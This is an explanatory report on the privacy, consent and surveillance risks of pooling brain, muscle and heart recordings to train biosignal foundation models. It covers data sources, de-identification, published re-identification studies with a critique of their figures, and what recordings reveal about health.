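# Privacy, surveillance and consent risks of neural and physiological recordings used in machine learning

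## What is recorded from the body, and how does it become training data?

A biosignal is a measurement of the body's activity over time, such as the electrical activity of the brain, heart or muscles. Doctors and scientists have recorded biosignals for more than a century, usually to diagnose one patient or answer one research question. Developers have recently begun to pool these recordings, often from dozens or hundreds of separate studies, to train biosignal foundation models. Such a model first learns general patterns from large amounts of mostly unlabelled signal, a stage called pretraining. Developers then adapt it to many tasks, such as detecting seizures or staging sleep.

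Many of the recordings come from patients, and they can contain information about health and mental state. Pooling them therefore raises questions about privacy, consent and possible use for surveillance. The answers depend a good deal on what a recording contains and how many parties handle it.

### Four signals and their sensors

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltages on the scalp that arise when large groups of cells in the brain's outer layer are active at the same time. According to *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026), clinicians have read these recordings for decades, with neurologists looking for the discharges that confirm epilepsy and sleep technicians scoring sleep in 30-second segments. The other three signals in common use come from muscles and the heart.

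| Signal | What it measures | Sensor | Sampling rate for training | Who records it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Electrical activity of the brain | Electrodes on the scalp, from a handful in a headband to over 100 in a research cap | 200 Hz | Hospitals, laboratories, headband makers |
| EMG (electromyography) | Electrical activity of muscles | Electrodes on the skin, for example in a wristband | 1,000 Hz | Clinics, laboratories, wristband makers |
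| ECG (electrocardiography) | Electrical activity of the heart | Electrodes on the chest and limbs | 200 Hz | Hospitals, some smartwatches |
| PPG (photoplethysmography) | Changes in blood volume with each heartbeat | A light and a light sensor against the skin | Roughly 25 to 125 Hz, depending on the device | Smartwatches, hospital finger clips |

The rates for the three electrical signals come from *NeuroRVQ* (Barmpas, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which uses them for a family of foundation models. A sampling rate has to be at least twice the highest frequency to be kept. The useful content of EEG and ECG lies mostly below 100 Hz, so 200 samples a second are enough, whereas muscle signals reach about 500 Hz. The original recordings are often sampled at higher rates. Laboratories commonly record EEG at 1,000 Hz, and Neurosity's consumer headset records eight channels at 256 Hz.

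Whether electromyography (EMG) counts as "neural data" depends on the legal definition. An EMG wristband measures muscle activity, but the muscle is responding to signals from peripheral nerves, which some definitions include and others don't.

### From a recording to a model

In *EEGDash Corpus*, Shahi, Aristimunha and Delorme (2026) follow ten seconds of one volunteer's EEG from a public archive to a training file. The archived recording has 65 channels sampled at 1,000 Hz. Their program drops any channel that is not EEG or has no known position on the head, filters out frequencies below 0.5 Hz and above 99.5 Hz, resamples the rest to 200 Hz and cuts it into ten-second windows. Resampling reduces each channel of a window from 10,000 numbers to 2,000.

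Researchers choose how much to clean the recordings before training. Shahi and colleagues removed no artefacts. Pan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *LaBraM at Scale*, removed flat or broken channels and then discarded 5.7 million of 41.6 million windows for severe quality problems. They took about 22,000 hours from the EEG archive of Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia for their largest collection, whereas *Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis* (2026) filtered the archive more strictly and kept only about 11,000. All of this cleaning is designed to remove noise from sources such as eye movements, muscle activity and loose electrodes, not to hide whose recording it is.

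Pretraining comes next. The program divides each window into short patches, often one second long for EEG, hides a share of them and has the model fill in the gaps. In its simplest form the model minimises

L = (1/|M|) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖², summed over the hidden patches i in M,

where xᵢ is the true patch, x̂ᵢ the model's guess and |M| the number of hidden patches. The signal supplies its own answers, so no expert has to label anything, and that is why developers can use archives that lack diagnoses or follow different protocols. Details vary. Pan and colleagues hide half of the input and have the model predict a code for each missing patch in place of the waveform. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPT*, worried that a model can fill short random gaps merely by drawing a line between the neighbouring points, so they hide points of similar amplitude instead.

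Training requires modest computing power by current AI standards. Shahi and colleagues trained a 69-million-parameter model in about a day on 16 graphics processors, which is within reach of a university department or small company.

After pretraining, the model turns any new recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs use in place of the signal. The model in *Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Health Age Using Wearables and Blood Biomarkers* (2026) reduced many days of Fitbit data to 384 numbers per person. To adapt a pretrained model to a task, developers either leave it unchanged and train a small classifier on the embeddings, or adjust all its parameters with labelled examples (fine-tuning). For a system that reads EEG in intensive care, the start-up Piramidal trained a model on public EEG and then fine-tuned it on curated recordings from Cleveland Clinic, according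 to the hospital.

It is unclear how much pretraining improves EEG models. *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski, 2026) compared 23 pretrained encoders with randomly initialized copies on 34 datasets, scoring agreement with the correct labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pretraining raised the score from 0.27 to 0.43 for sleep staging, but only from 0.07 to 0.10 for imagined movements. When both versions also received standard measurements of the signal, such as its power at each frequency, the average advantage of pretraining fell from 0.070 to 0.002. The encoders were kept frozen in these tests, but fine-tuning one model left a similar gap between its pretrained and random versions. These results bear on whether the benefit of pooling more recordings justifies the privacy risk.

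### Where outsiders gain access

Consumer neurotechnology depends on cloud analysis, phone apps and sharing features, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Neurotech consumer market atlas*. The manufacturer, and possibly its contractors, can therefore hold the signal from a device before anyone considers using it to train a model. With hospital and laboratory recordings, outsiders gain access later, by downloading them from archives where researchers have deposited them.

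Preparing the data creates more copies of it. Shahi and colleagues put 3.6 terabytes of converted windows, which are still recordings of people, on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Users must accept the licence terms before downloading them.

Other developers release the model's parameters (its weights) but no processed recordings, as Barmpas and colleagues did along with their code. Anyone who downloads the weights gets whatever they have retained from the people in the training data, but what they retain is a separate and harder question. Embeddings are also shared whenever one organisation runs the model and another uses its output. Their purpose is to keep information useful for predicting things about the person, even though they look like meaningless numbers. At the adaptation stage, a hospital or employer can also give an outside developer new recordings for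 fine-tuning.

### Who supplies the data

Chatbot developers could scrape the public internet, but *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) points out that brain data has no equivalent. The paper identifies two main sources: public archives from medicine and research, and the private holdings of companies.

The archives include OpenNeuro, DANDI (which specialises in neurophysiology) and the Temple University Hospital collection, which has recordings from over 14,000 patients. Public funders, notably the US National Institutes of Health, paid for many of the studies. PhysioNet, a repository of physiological recordings, is a main source of heart signals. *PhysioTRACE* (2026) lists PhysioNet's 2021 ECG collection and the hospital dataset MIMIC-IV-ECG as the training data for the model ECG-FM.

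Datasets described as "public" can have quite different terms of access. Shahi and colleagues traced the sources of REVE, a leading EEG model, and found that over 80% of its hours came from four clinical archives, all of which require registration or a signed agreement. They could redistribute 77 datasets, with 14,075 hours from 7,272 people. Of these datasets, 52 carry a CC0 dedication, which lets anyone use the data for any purpose without naming the source. The redistributable data also includes recordings from 2,192 participants in the Healthy Brain Network, a study of mental health and learning disorders in children, under a licence that requires attribution and sharing on the same terms.

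Company data is harder to count. Hanley and colleagues list makers of EEG headbands, Meta with its EMG wristband, and the implant companies Neuralink, Paradromics and Synchron, which receive continuous signals from inside patients' bodies. The best-documented recent case is that of Interaxon, which makes the Muse headband. Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026) reports that the company trained a model on about 50,000 hours of its users' recordings after removing names and email addresses. A headline in Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* gives a figure of tens of millions of hours for sleep trackers, but this is the amount of data collected, not the size of the Muse training set.

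Developers also mix the two sources, a practice Hanley and colleagues call stitching. The headset company Emotiv trained a model on both patients' clinical recordings from the Temple archive and its own customers' headset sessions. This raises the question of whether the patients agreed to such reuse.

Some firms treat brain data as the product. Brain.space, which makes an EEG helmet, raised $11 million in 2025 for what it calls a Brain-Data-as-a-Service system, according to HLTH's *Brain.space Secures $11M to Grow Its Mental Model Platform* (2025). The company aims to standardise recordings and license them to developers who want to predict behaviour. Other firms make recordings to order. Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian article *Мозкові хвилі стали наступним кроком до фізичного ШІ*, describes a trial in which the data company Encord recorded the brainwaves of a worker who was producing training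 data for robots. Brain data does not yet have a mature resale market like those for browsing or location data, but Hanley and colleagues think one is likely because young companies need revenue and many already reserve broad rights to share de-identified brain data.

### How much data

Hanley and colleagues compare a conventional seizure detector, which might learn from about 80 hours of EEG, with the foundation model BrainWave, which was trained on over 40,000 hours of scalp and implanted recordings. *REVE* (El Ouahidi, Lys and colleagues, 2025) later used over 60,000 hours from 25,000 people, and Pan and colleagues reached 79,910 hours from 505 datasets in November 2026. Most of the growth between Pan and colleagues' last two collections came from a database of patients in intensive care after cardiac arrest, which now makes up more than a third of the total. For Piramidal's commercial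 model, the American Hospital Association's *4 Takeaways on Cleveland Clinic's New AI Co-Pilot for Brain ICU Care* cites the chief executive's figure of nearly a million hours of public and proprietary data.

Wearable datasets are much larger. *BCG-FM* (2026), a paper on a heart model for bed sensors, mentions a PPG model trained on about 141,000 Apple Watch users and two models trained on 40 and 60 million hours of wearable data. Hours are a poor unit for comparing datasets, because the 40 million hours are per-minute summaries rather than raw waveforms. For EEG, the number of electrodes also matters. The public dataset that Shahi and colleagues assembled has 23% as many hours as REVE's, but they estimate that it has 79% as much training material when channels are counted.

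Hanley and colleagues expect demand for data to keep growing, because the studies they cite show accuracy rising with data volume and no sign of levelling off. Newer evidence is more mixed. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the benefit peaked near 22,000 hours for a small model and near 40,000 for a larger one, and their best fine-tuned model used the 49,628-hour collection rather than the largest one. Shahi and colleagues retrained REVE on openly licensed data alone. With the model frozen, the retrained version came within 0.002 of the original's average score, but it scored lower than the original after fine-tuning. A developer's claim that a model needs every available clinical archive can therefore be tested, and for some uses it may be wrong.

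### Why people share recordings

The case for sharing recordings is still strong. An expert may spend days marking a few minutes of relevant EEG activity, and no single hospital sees enough cases of a rare condition such as Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which strikes about one person in a million each year. Hanley and colleagues report that BrainWave needed only five examples to learn to detect early Alzheimer's disease. They also note that one recent brain-computer interface took 16 hours to calibrate to its user, which a pretrained model might cut to minutes. Cleveland Clinic's system is designed to read a full day of EEG in seconds. Some people want to donate their data for these reasons. *Donating brainwaves data could help millions with disabilities regain autonomy, group says* (Combs, 2025) covers a coalition collecting brain signals to build tools for disabled people. Open archives also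 let other scientists check published results.

### What removing a name does

Those who share recordings usually promise to protect the people recorded, but three terms for that protection are easy to confuse. An invented patient, Maria Keller, can serve as an example.

| | Original | De-identified | Pseudonymised | Anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Maria Keller | – | P-0172 | – |
| Hospital number | 448213 | – | – | – |
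| Born | 14 March 1961 | 1961 | 1961 | – |
| Recorded | 3 June 2019 | 2019 | 2019 | – |
| Diagnosis | Epilepsy | Epilepsy | Epilepsy | Epilepsy (whole group) |
| EEG | 20 minutes, 19 channels | The same 20 minutes | The same 20 minutes | Average spectrum of 400 patients |

De-identification removes names and other direct identifiers. Pseudonymisation replaces them with a code that someone, here the hospital, can still link to the patient. Anonymisation is stricter and changes the data until nobody can reasonably identify the person. The law has its own tests for what "reasonably" means. Averaging recordings across a group is an easy way to anonymise them, but the average is of little use for pretraining, which needs the waveform.

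Writers often use these terms loosely. Hanley and colleagues describe public brain datasets as anonymised, but many of these datasets still hold one entry per person under a participant code. Shahi and colleagues used such codes to check that no child appeared in two releases of the Healthy Brain Network. Interaxon's removal of names and email addresses is also de-identification. Maria Keller's EEG is identical in the first three columns of the table, so removing her name protects her only if nobody can recognise her from the waveform or the details left with it.

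## Can a recording without a name be traced to a person?

Someone could trace Maria Keller's unnamed EEG back to her if they had a second recording labeled with her name and could tell that both came from the same person. Researchers have shown many times that this kind of matching works in small groups of volunteers. An outsider would face harder conditions, such as recordings made years apart, different equipment and uncertainty about whether the person is in the archive. Each of these lowers accuracy, although in most tests it stays far above chance.

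### Why recordings differ between people

According to *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing* (Wang, Khatibi and colleagues, 2025), the shape and timing of ECG waves depend on the heart's anatomy, the pathways that conduct the signal and the nerves that regulate the heartbeat. PPG picks up related traits, such as the shape of each pulse and the variation in time between beats.

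EEG differs between people in the strength of each frequency and in how closely activity at one electrode follows activity at another. Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues note in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (2026) that blinks and muscle activity also leave individual patterns in the recording. Developers who skip artefact removal, as Shahi and colleagues did, keep those patterns in their training files.

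Developers first saw differences between people's muscle signals (EMG) as a problem, because a program that learns hand gestures from one group of people performs poorly on others. Pradhan, He and Jiang (2022), in *Multi-day dataset of forearm and wrist electromyogram for hand gesture recognition*, take this as a sign that muscle signals contain individual traits.

These traits are only partly stable. Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe (2025), in *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics*, studied the EEG of 345 people who came to the laboratory 17 times on average. They trained a neural network to place samples from the same person close together and samples from different people far apart. The average distance was 0.75 between a person's own samples and 0.97 between samples from different people. However, the samples also clustered by session and by headset. Hair growth, small shifts of the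 electrodes, stress and electrical noise in the room can change the signal from day to day.

Training and testing a program on different parts of the same session can mislead researchers, because the program can succeed by picking up the noise in the room or the position of the electrodes that day.

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which measure the magnetic fields of brain activity, can identify people, but differences between recording sessions can make people seem more identifiable than they are. Researchers recorded eight people on one visit each while they read a chapter of *Harry Potter*. A program identified the right person 94% of the time from a single instant of activity, compared with 12.5% for guessing. But the visits were on different days, so the program could have relied on the conditions of each visit. The researchers therefore looked for "brainprints", patterns that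 persist between visits. In two groups of four people, the timing and frequency of the responses identified nearly everyone across separate days. In a group of 77, the relationships between sensors matched a person's recording at rest with one made during a memory task 77% of the time, although both recordings were made on the same day.

The most convincing test compared recordings from two kinds of machine. The researchers compared the MEG of 15 people with their EEG, recorded on a different day while they looked at the same pictures, and matched 43% of the people correctly, against about 7% for guessing. Because the matching worked across machines, the patterns it relied on must come largely from the person rather than the equipment.

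### What a linkage attack needs

A linkage attack requires a named recording of the person from outside the archive. Wang and colleagues list wearables, telehealth platforms and leaked medical records as possible sources. A company that sells smartwatches or EEG headbands may already hold recordings tied to customer accounts.

An attacker who has no named recording can still match two unnamed ones. The match reveals that the same person took part in both studies, but not who that person is. It can still harm them, as Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026) point out in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, because an attacker who links separate releases can collect everything they contain about one person and guess more reliably about that person's health.

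Pernet and colleagues focus on the difference between matching a recording to a person and naming that person. The 26 authors, most of them neuroimaging researchers, rated 34 types of brain data from 1 to 5 on how likely each was to single out one person and, separately, how likely it was to lead to that person's identity (re-identification). Raw EEG and MEG scored 3 for singling out and 2 for re-identification. The power spectrum, which summarises how strong each frequency is, scored 4 and 2.5. Only MRI and CT scans that still include the face scored high on both, because face-recognition software can match them with photographs from social media. EEG has no comparable public reference collection. The authors also ask their colleagues to stop claiming "identification" when they have shown only that recordings are distinctive, since data protection officers may take the word literally.

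Their argument is convincing when an ordinary outsider is trying to identify the person recorded. It is weaker when a headset maker or hospital with its own named recordings is trying, and a large leak of those recordings would weaken it for outsiders too. The ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements, and only four people joined the group discussion that covered EEG. The ratings are also for a recording on its own, whereas most archives include at least age and sex.

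An attacker may also not know whether the person is in the archive. Researchers test this in different ways:

- In closed-set identification, the person is certain to be on the list. The program picks the most similar candidate, so it always produces a name.
- In open-set identification, the person may be missing, and the program must be able to answer "nobody".
- In verification, the program compares a recording with one claimed identity and answers yes or no, as in a login.

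Closed-set tests are realistic for some attackers. Pernet and colleagues give the example of a neighbour who knows that a woman took part in a study and only has to work out which entry is hers. Someone who compares a leaked file of heart recordings with a public archive does not know whether the same people appear in both, so an open-set test is more realistic for that case.

Researchers usually summarise verification by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the program accepts the wrong person as often as it rejects the right one. Guessing gives 50%. In *NeuroIDBench*, Chaurasia, Fallahi and colleagues (2024) compared EEG login methods on public datasets. The average equal error rate was 2.87% when the training data included the impostors' recordings and 4.6% when it did not. Most earlier studies had tested only impostors whose recordings were in the training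 data, which is the easier case.

### An attack on public ECG recordings

Wang and colleagues tested a linkage attack in which the attacker does not know who is in the public dataset. Their program converts every ECG to 250 samples per second and cuts it into eight-second windows of 2,000 samples. It then works in two stages.

In the first stage, a neural network estimates the probability P(y | x) that window x came from each person y it has learned to recognise, and the program picks the most probable person. The network is a vision transformer, a design first developed for images. It divides each window into 100 short patches and learns how they relate to one another.

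The second stage decides whether to trust that answer. The program compares the highest probability with a confidence threshold Φ:

- if max P(y | x) ≥ Φ, it reports the person;
- if max P(y | x) < Φ, it reports "unknown".

The attacker sets Φ using the program's confidence scores for known people, for example at a level that most of those scores exceed. Without this threshold, the program would give every stranger the name of the known person they most resembled.

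The recordings came from five public datasets, three of which cover arrhythmias or heart failure. The abstract reports 109 participants, but the datasets listed in the paper add up to 106. The program identified 85% of samples correctly, compared with 72% for an older type of neural network and 54% for a simpler statistical method. At the threshold the authors prefer, the program mistook 15.6% of unknown people for known ones and failed to recognize 12.8% of the known people.

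There are reasons to be careful with these figures. Accuracy was 74% in the test the paper calls realistic. The headline 85% is much closer to the 86% the program reached when the attacker had full access to the public dataset. A separate table lists the two error rates as 12% and 18%, with no explanation of the difference. A stricter threshold should reject more strangers but miss more known people, yet in the paper both errors fall as the threshold rises, from 40.5% and 35.8% at the lowest setting to 15.6% and 12.8% at the highest.

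The most serious weakness is that the program may have matched windows only minutes apart in a single recording. The training and test windows of the known people come from the same datasets, and the paper mentions no separate sessions. A real attacker would have to match a hospital ECG with, say, a smartwatch reading from another year.

Even if the error rates held up outside the laboratory, most matches could still be wrong. The following calculation applies Wang and colleagues' rates to invented numbers and is not from their paper. Suppose an attacker checks 1,000 recordings, 50 of which belong to people in the public dataset. The program would miss 12.8% of the 50 and correctly flag about 44. It would also wrongly flag 15.6% of the other 950, or about 148. Fewer than a quarter of the 192 flags would be right.

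In general, if p is the share of recordings that belong to people in the dataset, the share of flags that are right is

0.872p / (0.872p + 0.156(1 − p)).

| Recordings from people in the dataset | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 1,000 | 9 | 154 | 5% |
| 50 of 1,000 | 44 | 148 | 23% |
| 150 of 1,000 | 131 | 133 | 50% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 436 | 78 | 85% |

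A flag is therefore more likely to be right than wrong only when at least about 15% of the recordings belong to people in the dataset. This calculation favors the attacker because it counts a flag as right whenever the person is in the dataset, even if the program attaches the wrong name.

The result changes if the attacker has other information. Someone who knows that a colleague took part in a study at a certain hospital starts with a high p, so most of the false alarms disappear. Searching an archive for anyone identifiable is much less reliable than searching for one person known to be in it. False matches can also do harm, because an insurer or employer who believed one would attribute a stranger's heart disease to the wrong person.

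*ECG de-anonymization* (Aguelal and Palmieri, 2025) reports higher accuracy for another ECG attack. The attack combined a neural network with measurements specific to ECG and correctly matched an average of 97.22% of recordings in MIT-BIH, a family of datasets that also supplied most of Wang and colleagues' participants. The best previous attack had reached 81.9%. The paper describes the results on two other public datasets, including MIMIC-IV, as consistent. The improvement shows that a better program can match more of the same recordings, so a dataset that looked safe at its release may not remain so. But MIT-BIH covers so few people that even an accuracy near 100% is little evidence of how well the attack would work on an archive with tens of thousands of patients.

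### Larger groups and longer gaps

By April 2022, at least 72 studies had identified people from wearable sensor data. Of the 57 that reported a rate of correct identification, 53 reported one between 86% and 100%, and some needed only a second or two of data. However, 68 of the 72 studies had fewer than 100 participants. The EEG studies averaged 20 people and the ECG studies 15. Most studies collected all their data in one session or within a short period, and every study gave the program a complete list of the participants.

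These results established that biosignals contain identifying information, but they could not show whether an attack would work on an archive of realistic size. *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale* (2026) makes the same criticism of ECG research, where recognition rates above 95% usually come from small databases and controlled conditions.

**ECG.** *ECG Biometrics with ArcFace-Inception* (Scagnetto, 2026) reports the largest test so far. Scagnetto trained a network on about 60,000 ECGs from 11,647 patients in Trieste, then used it to try to match recordings, made at least 30 days apart, of people it had not been trained on. This is more worrying than Wang and colleagues' test in one respect, because an attacker with such a network would not have to train it on the targets, and one named recording of each could be enough.

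Among 20,716 other patients from Trieste, the right person ranked first 95.1% of the time. The rate was 82.9% among 63,895 patients in MIMIC-IV-ECG, which is part of ECG-FM's training data, and 68.8% among 118,756 patients of Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. The larger groups explain only part of this decline, because Scagnetto cleaned the Trieste data more thoroughly and kept only recordings from one type of device.

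A separate experiment varied only the size of the group. With two ECGs per patient, accuracy fell from 75.2% among 500 people to 65.5% among 7,000. With seven per patient, it fell from 92.2% to 87.7%. Making the group 14 times as large lowered accuracy by less than ten percentage points, while using seven ECGs per patient instead of two raised it by more than that. Patients who return to the same hospital year after year are therefore easier to identify than those who went once.

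Time mattered about as much. Scagnetto held the number of patients constant and varied the gap between the two recordings:

| Gap between the two ECGs | MIMIC-IV-ECG (14,521 patients) | Emory (14,763 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 78.5% | 68.6% |
| 2 years | 74.7% | 64.5% |
| 3 years | 71.6% | 60.5% |
| 4 years | 68.3% | 57.8% |
| 5 years | 64.3% | 55.6% |

Even after five years, the program picked the right person out of more than 14,000 over half the time. An attacker could ignore doubtful matches. When Scagnetto kept only matches with an estimated confidence of at least 90%, they covered 58.9% of the MIMIC recordings and 35.7% of the Emory recordings. Only 1.7% of the retained matches were wrong for MIMIC and 3.3% for Emory.

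All of these tests were closed-set, meaning that every recording had a match in the group, and Scagnetto says that the results do not describe a search in which some people are missing. Open-set tests, which do cover that case, have been much smaller. *ECG Identity Authentication in Open-set with Multi-model Pretraining* (2025) mixed 30 known people with 30 to 300 unknown ones, and a score combining correct naming with correct rejection stayed above 95%. That is encouraging for a login system with 30 users, but it does not show how well identification would work in a national archive.

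Scagnetto also found that accuracy dropped markedly when the sampling rate fell from 500 to 250 Hz. Resampling to 200 Hz before pretraining may therefore make the files somewhat harder to match than the originals, but it is unlikely to give much protection, since Wang and colleagues used 250 Hz recordings.

Muhaimin and Nagarajan report the best recent result for recognising people from EEG across two sessions. They trained programs on recordings of people imagining movements in the first session, then tested them on the second. The strongest program identified the right person in 90.8% of individual trials, both in a dataset of nine people and in one of 54. Pooling all of a person's trials raised accuracy to 100% in the smaller dataset but left it almost unchanged in the larger one, at 90.7% (49 of 54 people).

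The effect of group size depended on the method. One of their five programs fell from 87.0% to 66.1% when the group grew from nine to all 54 people in the same dataset, while the strongest one did well even with the full group. Fifty-four people are still very few compared with the 14,000 patients in the Temple archive, and this test too was closed-set. (Muhaimin and Nagarajan's main aim was to remove the identifying patterns, which is a matter for the discussion of safe sharing.)

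Fallahi and colleagues provide the best evidence on the effects of time and equipment. They trained on 230 people and tested on 100 others, measuring verification rather than identification. With one second of EEG, the equal error rate was 6.7% a day after the first recording and 14.3% after a year. It reached 24.6% in the fourth year and 47.5% in the fifth, which is almost as bad as guessing. However, there were too few recordings from those two years for the figures to be reliable. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) mentions an older result that identification can become harder within days of the first recording.

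Changing the headset could increase the error more than waiting a year between recordings. The error was about 12.5% between two similar headsets, but 39% to 44% between one of these and a model from another maker. An attacker might still be able to match recordings from different devices, because very few people in the training data had used both. With more such people, the network might have learned to ignore the difference.

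The study also simulated consumer headsets by using only the electrodes each one has. With the Muse 2's four electrode positions, the error rose from 10.3% to 18.2%, but using four seconds of signal instead of one lowered it to 13.1%. The Muse sessions Interaxon used to train its model presumably last much longer than four seconds. However, the simulation used laboratory sensors, which probably give a cleaner signal than a headband worn at home.

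Even an error rate of a few percent makes searching an archive unreliable. Suppose the attacker sets Fallahi and colleagues' program to accept only one wrong person in 1,000. With four seconds of EEG, it then fails to recognise the right person half the time. A comparison with 14,000 patients would also produce about 14 false matches. Fallahi and colleagues found that varying the size of the group from 2 to 99 people had little effect on verification, because each comparison remains equally hard. Group size has a large effect on identification, because each additional comparison is another chance to be wrong.

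Attackers may get better at matching recordings to people. Fallahi and colleagues found that the error fell steadily with each doubling of the number of people in the training data, and they estimate that data from 2,000 to 16,000 people might bring EEG close to the standards for commercial biometrics. Archives for foundation models already include more people than that, although a matching program also needs repeated sessions from the same people to learn what stays the same. If the estimate is right, pooling recordings increases the risk both by exposing more people and by supplying the data for better matching.

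Muscle signals (EMG) can identify people within a session about as well as EEG can. In *Biometric From Surface Electromyogram (sEMG)*, He and Jiang (2020) identified the right person 90.3% of the time from 0.8 seconds of a single hand gesture. Pradhan and colleagues later recorded 43 people on three days over four weeks and reported equal error rates of 2.8% at the forearm and 3.8% at the wrist. They trained on six repetitions of a gesture and tested on the seventh, apparently from the same day, so these rates do not measure how well identification works across days. They warn that electrode shifts and skin changes between days seriously affect such systems. The team deliberately left no marks on participants' skin, so that the electrodes would move slightly between visits, as a wristband does.

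*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a more recent and less cautious survey, reports that deep learning has identified people from EMG with high accuracy across several sessions and days. It concludes that the long-term records of a prosthetic hand amount to a biometric register, even if nobody designed them for identification. The same reasoning would apply to the records of a wristband that people use every day to control a computer. It is less clear for EMG than for EEG how well matching would work after a change of device.

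**PPG.** There is less evidence on PPG, although far more people wear a PPG sensor than any other device discussed here. In Help Net Security's *Your heartbeat could reveal your identity, even in anonymized datasets*, Wang said his group had reproduced the attack on PPG from a smartphone dataset, with success rates comparable to those for ECG, but gave no figures. *PPG as a Bridge* (2026), which uses the pulse to confirm a user's identity across devices, describes its accuracy as promising but possibly too low where security is critical.

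*Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures* (Sharma, Pölönen and colleagues, 2026) matched MRI scans of the same person almost perfectly across scanners and years, without training data and even after the face and skull were removed. No biosignal has been matched nearly as accurately under similar conditions, so Help Net Security overstates the case when it describes heart signals as being as unique as fingerprints. Heart signals are distinctive, but they change over time and are affected by the sensor.

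### Has anyone been identified this way?

None of these studies reports that anyone has named a real participant from a biosignal alone. The researchers already knew whose recordings they had, or at least the participant codes, and counted how often a program matched a recording to the right person or code. Naming a stranger in a public archive is so far a feared outcome. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, since a company or criminal who succeeded would have little reason to publish the result.

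People have been identified from the details that accompany health data. In the 1990s a researcher found the Massachusetts governor's records in insurance data that the state had released without names. Pernet and colleagues cite the online exposure of confidential UK Biobank health records in 2026 as a warning about sharing too much associated information. They also cite evidence that demographic details are more likely than clinical scores to identify participants in brain studies, because many demographic combinations occur only once.

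Combining such details with the waveform makes a person easier to identify than using either alone. In the Temple archive example, a strict EEG comparison with 14,000 patients would produce about 14 false matches. If the attacker knew Maria Keller's year of birth and the year of her recording, and these left only 140 candidates, the expected number of false matches would fall to 0.14. The program would then only have to distinguish her from a small group, which is the task that programs perform best. Wang therefore advises institutions to remove or blur exact times, device identifiers and site codes before they share ECGs.

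*Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026) found that embeddings from EEG models can also be matched to people when reference samples are available, so attackers may not need the recording itself.

Wang considers the current risk lower for EEG than for ECG because EEG datasets are smaller and more varied. The evidence mostly supports him. Scagnetto matched ECGs among more than 100,000 patients, whereas the best EEG result across sessions involves 54 people, and EEG matching becomes much less accurate when the headset changes. Hospitals also record ECGs in a fairly standard way, and some smartwatches now record them, so an attacker is more likely to find a named ECG than a named EEG.

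EEG datasets are larger now that developers pool them for models such as REVE. Wang expects the risk of re-identification to grow as consumer headsets spread. To identify someone in an EEG archive, an attacker needs another recording already linked to that person's name. Attackers now usually lack one, but a headset sold with a user account can produce it.

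## What can a recording reveal about health and mental state?

Once someone knows that an EEG is Maria Keller's, they can try to learn things from it that she never told them. This is called attribute inference, which means predicting a trait or state, such as a diagnosis or sleepiness, from a recording or an embedding. A headset maker that already knows its customers' names can do this without first matching a recording to a person.

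The attacker first collects recordings from other people whose trait is known, for example EEGs that a hospital has labelled "epilepsy" or "no epilepsy". A program f turns each recording x into numbers, either simple measurements of the signal or a foundation model's embedding. A classifier g then learns which numbers go with which label. For a new recording, the prediction is

ŷ = g(f(x)).

The attacker needs labels for other people but not for Maria Keller. With a foundation model, a few labels can be enough. Hanley and colleagues report that BrainWave needed fewer than ten labelled examples to tell children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from other children.

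An accuracy figure means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of guessing. If 90 of 100 people are healthy, a program that labels everyone healthy is right 90% of the time. It also matters whether the test was subject-disjoint, meaning that no person appeared in both the training and test data. Otherwise the program can recognise the person and repeat the diagnosis from the training data. In 2024 researchers compared the two kinds of test and found that EEG programs for detecting Alzheimer's disease were much less accurate on people who were not in the training data. Most of the published EEG studies they reviewed had allowed segments from the same person into both sets.

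### Age, sex and disease

Heart recordings can reveal a person's sex and approximate age. In 2019, researchers at the Mayo Clinic trained a neural network on ECGs from nearly 500,000 patients and tested it on about 275,000 others. It identified the correct sex for 90% of them, compared with about half for guessing, and its age estimates were off by seven years on average. Dutch researchers reported in 2018 that a network predicted sex from EEG with just over 80% accuracy, using recordings from about 1,300 people.

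Few people would mind a stranger learning their sex or approximate age, but these details can make linkage attacks easier. If an archive withholds them for that reason, its recordings may still partly reveal them.

How well a program can detect a disease depends on how clearly the disease shows in the signal. Atrial fibrillation, a common arrhythmia, makes the gaps between heartbeats irregular, and an optical sensor on the wrist can measure those gaps. In a 2019 study of about 419,000 Apple Watch wearers, the watch flagged an irregular pulse in 0.5% of them. Some of those people later wore an ECG patch along with the watch. When the watch flagged an irregular pulse again, the patch showed atrial fibrillation at the same time in 84% of cases.

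Epilepsy can also leave visible marks in a recording. SCORE-AI, a program published in 2023, was trained on more than 30,000 EEGs to separate normal recordings from four kinds of abnormal ones, two of them typical of epilepsy. In tests, it scored an abnormal recording higher than a normal one 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the category, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was similar to that of human experts. However, epileptic discharges come and go, so Maria Keller's 20 minutes of EEG might contain none, and the program would then probably classify the recording as normal.

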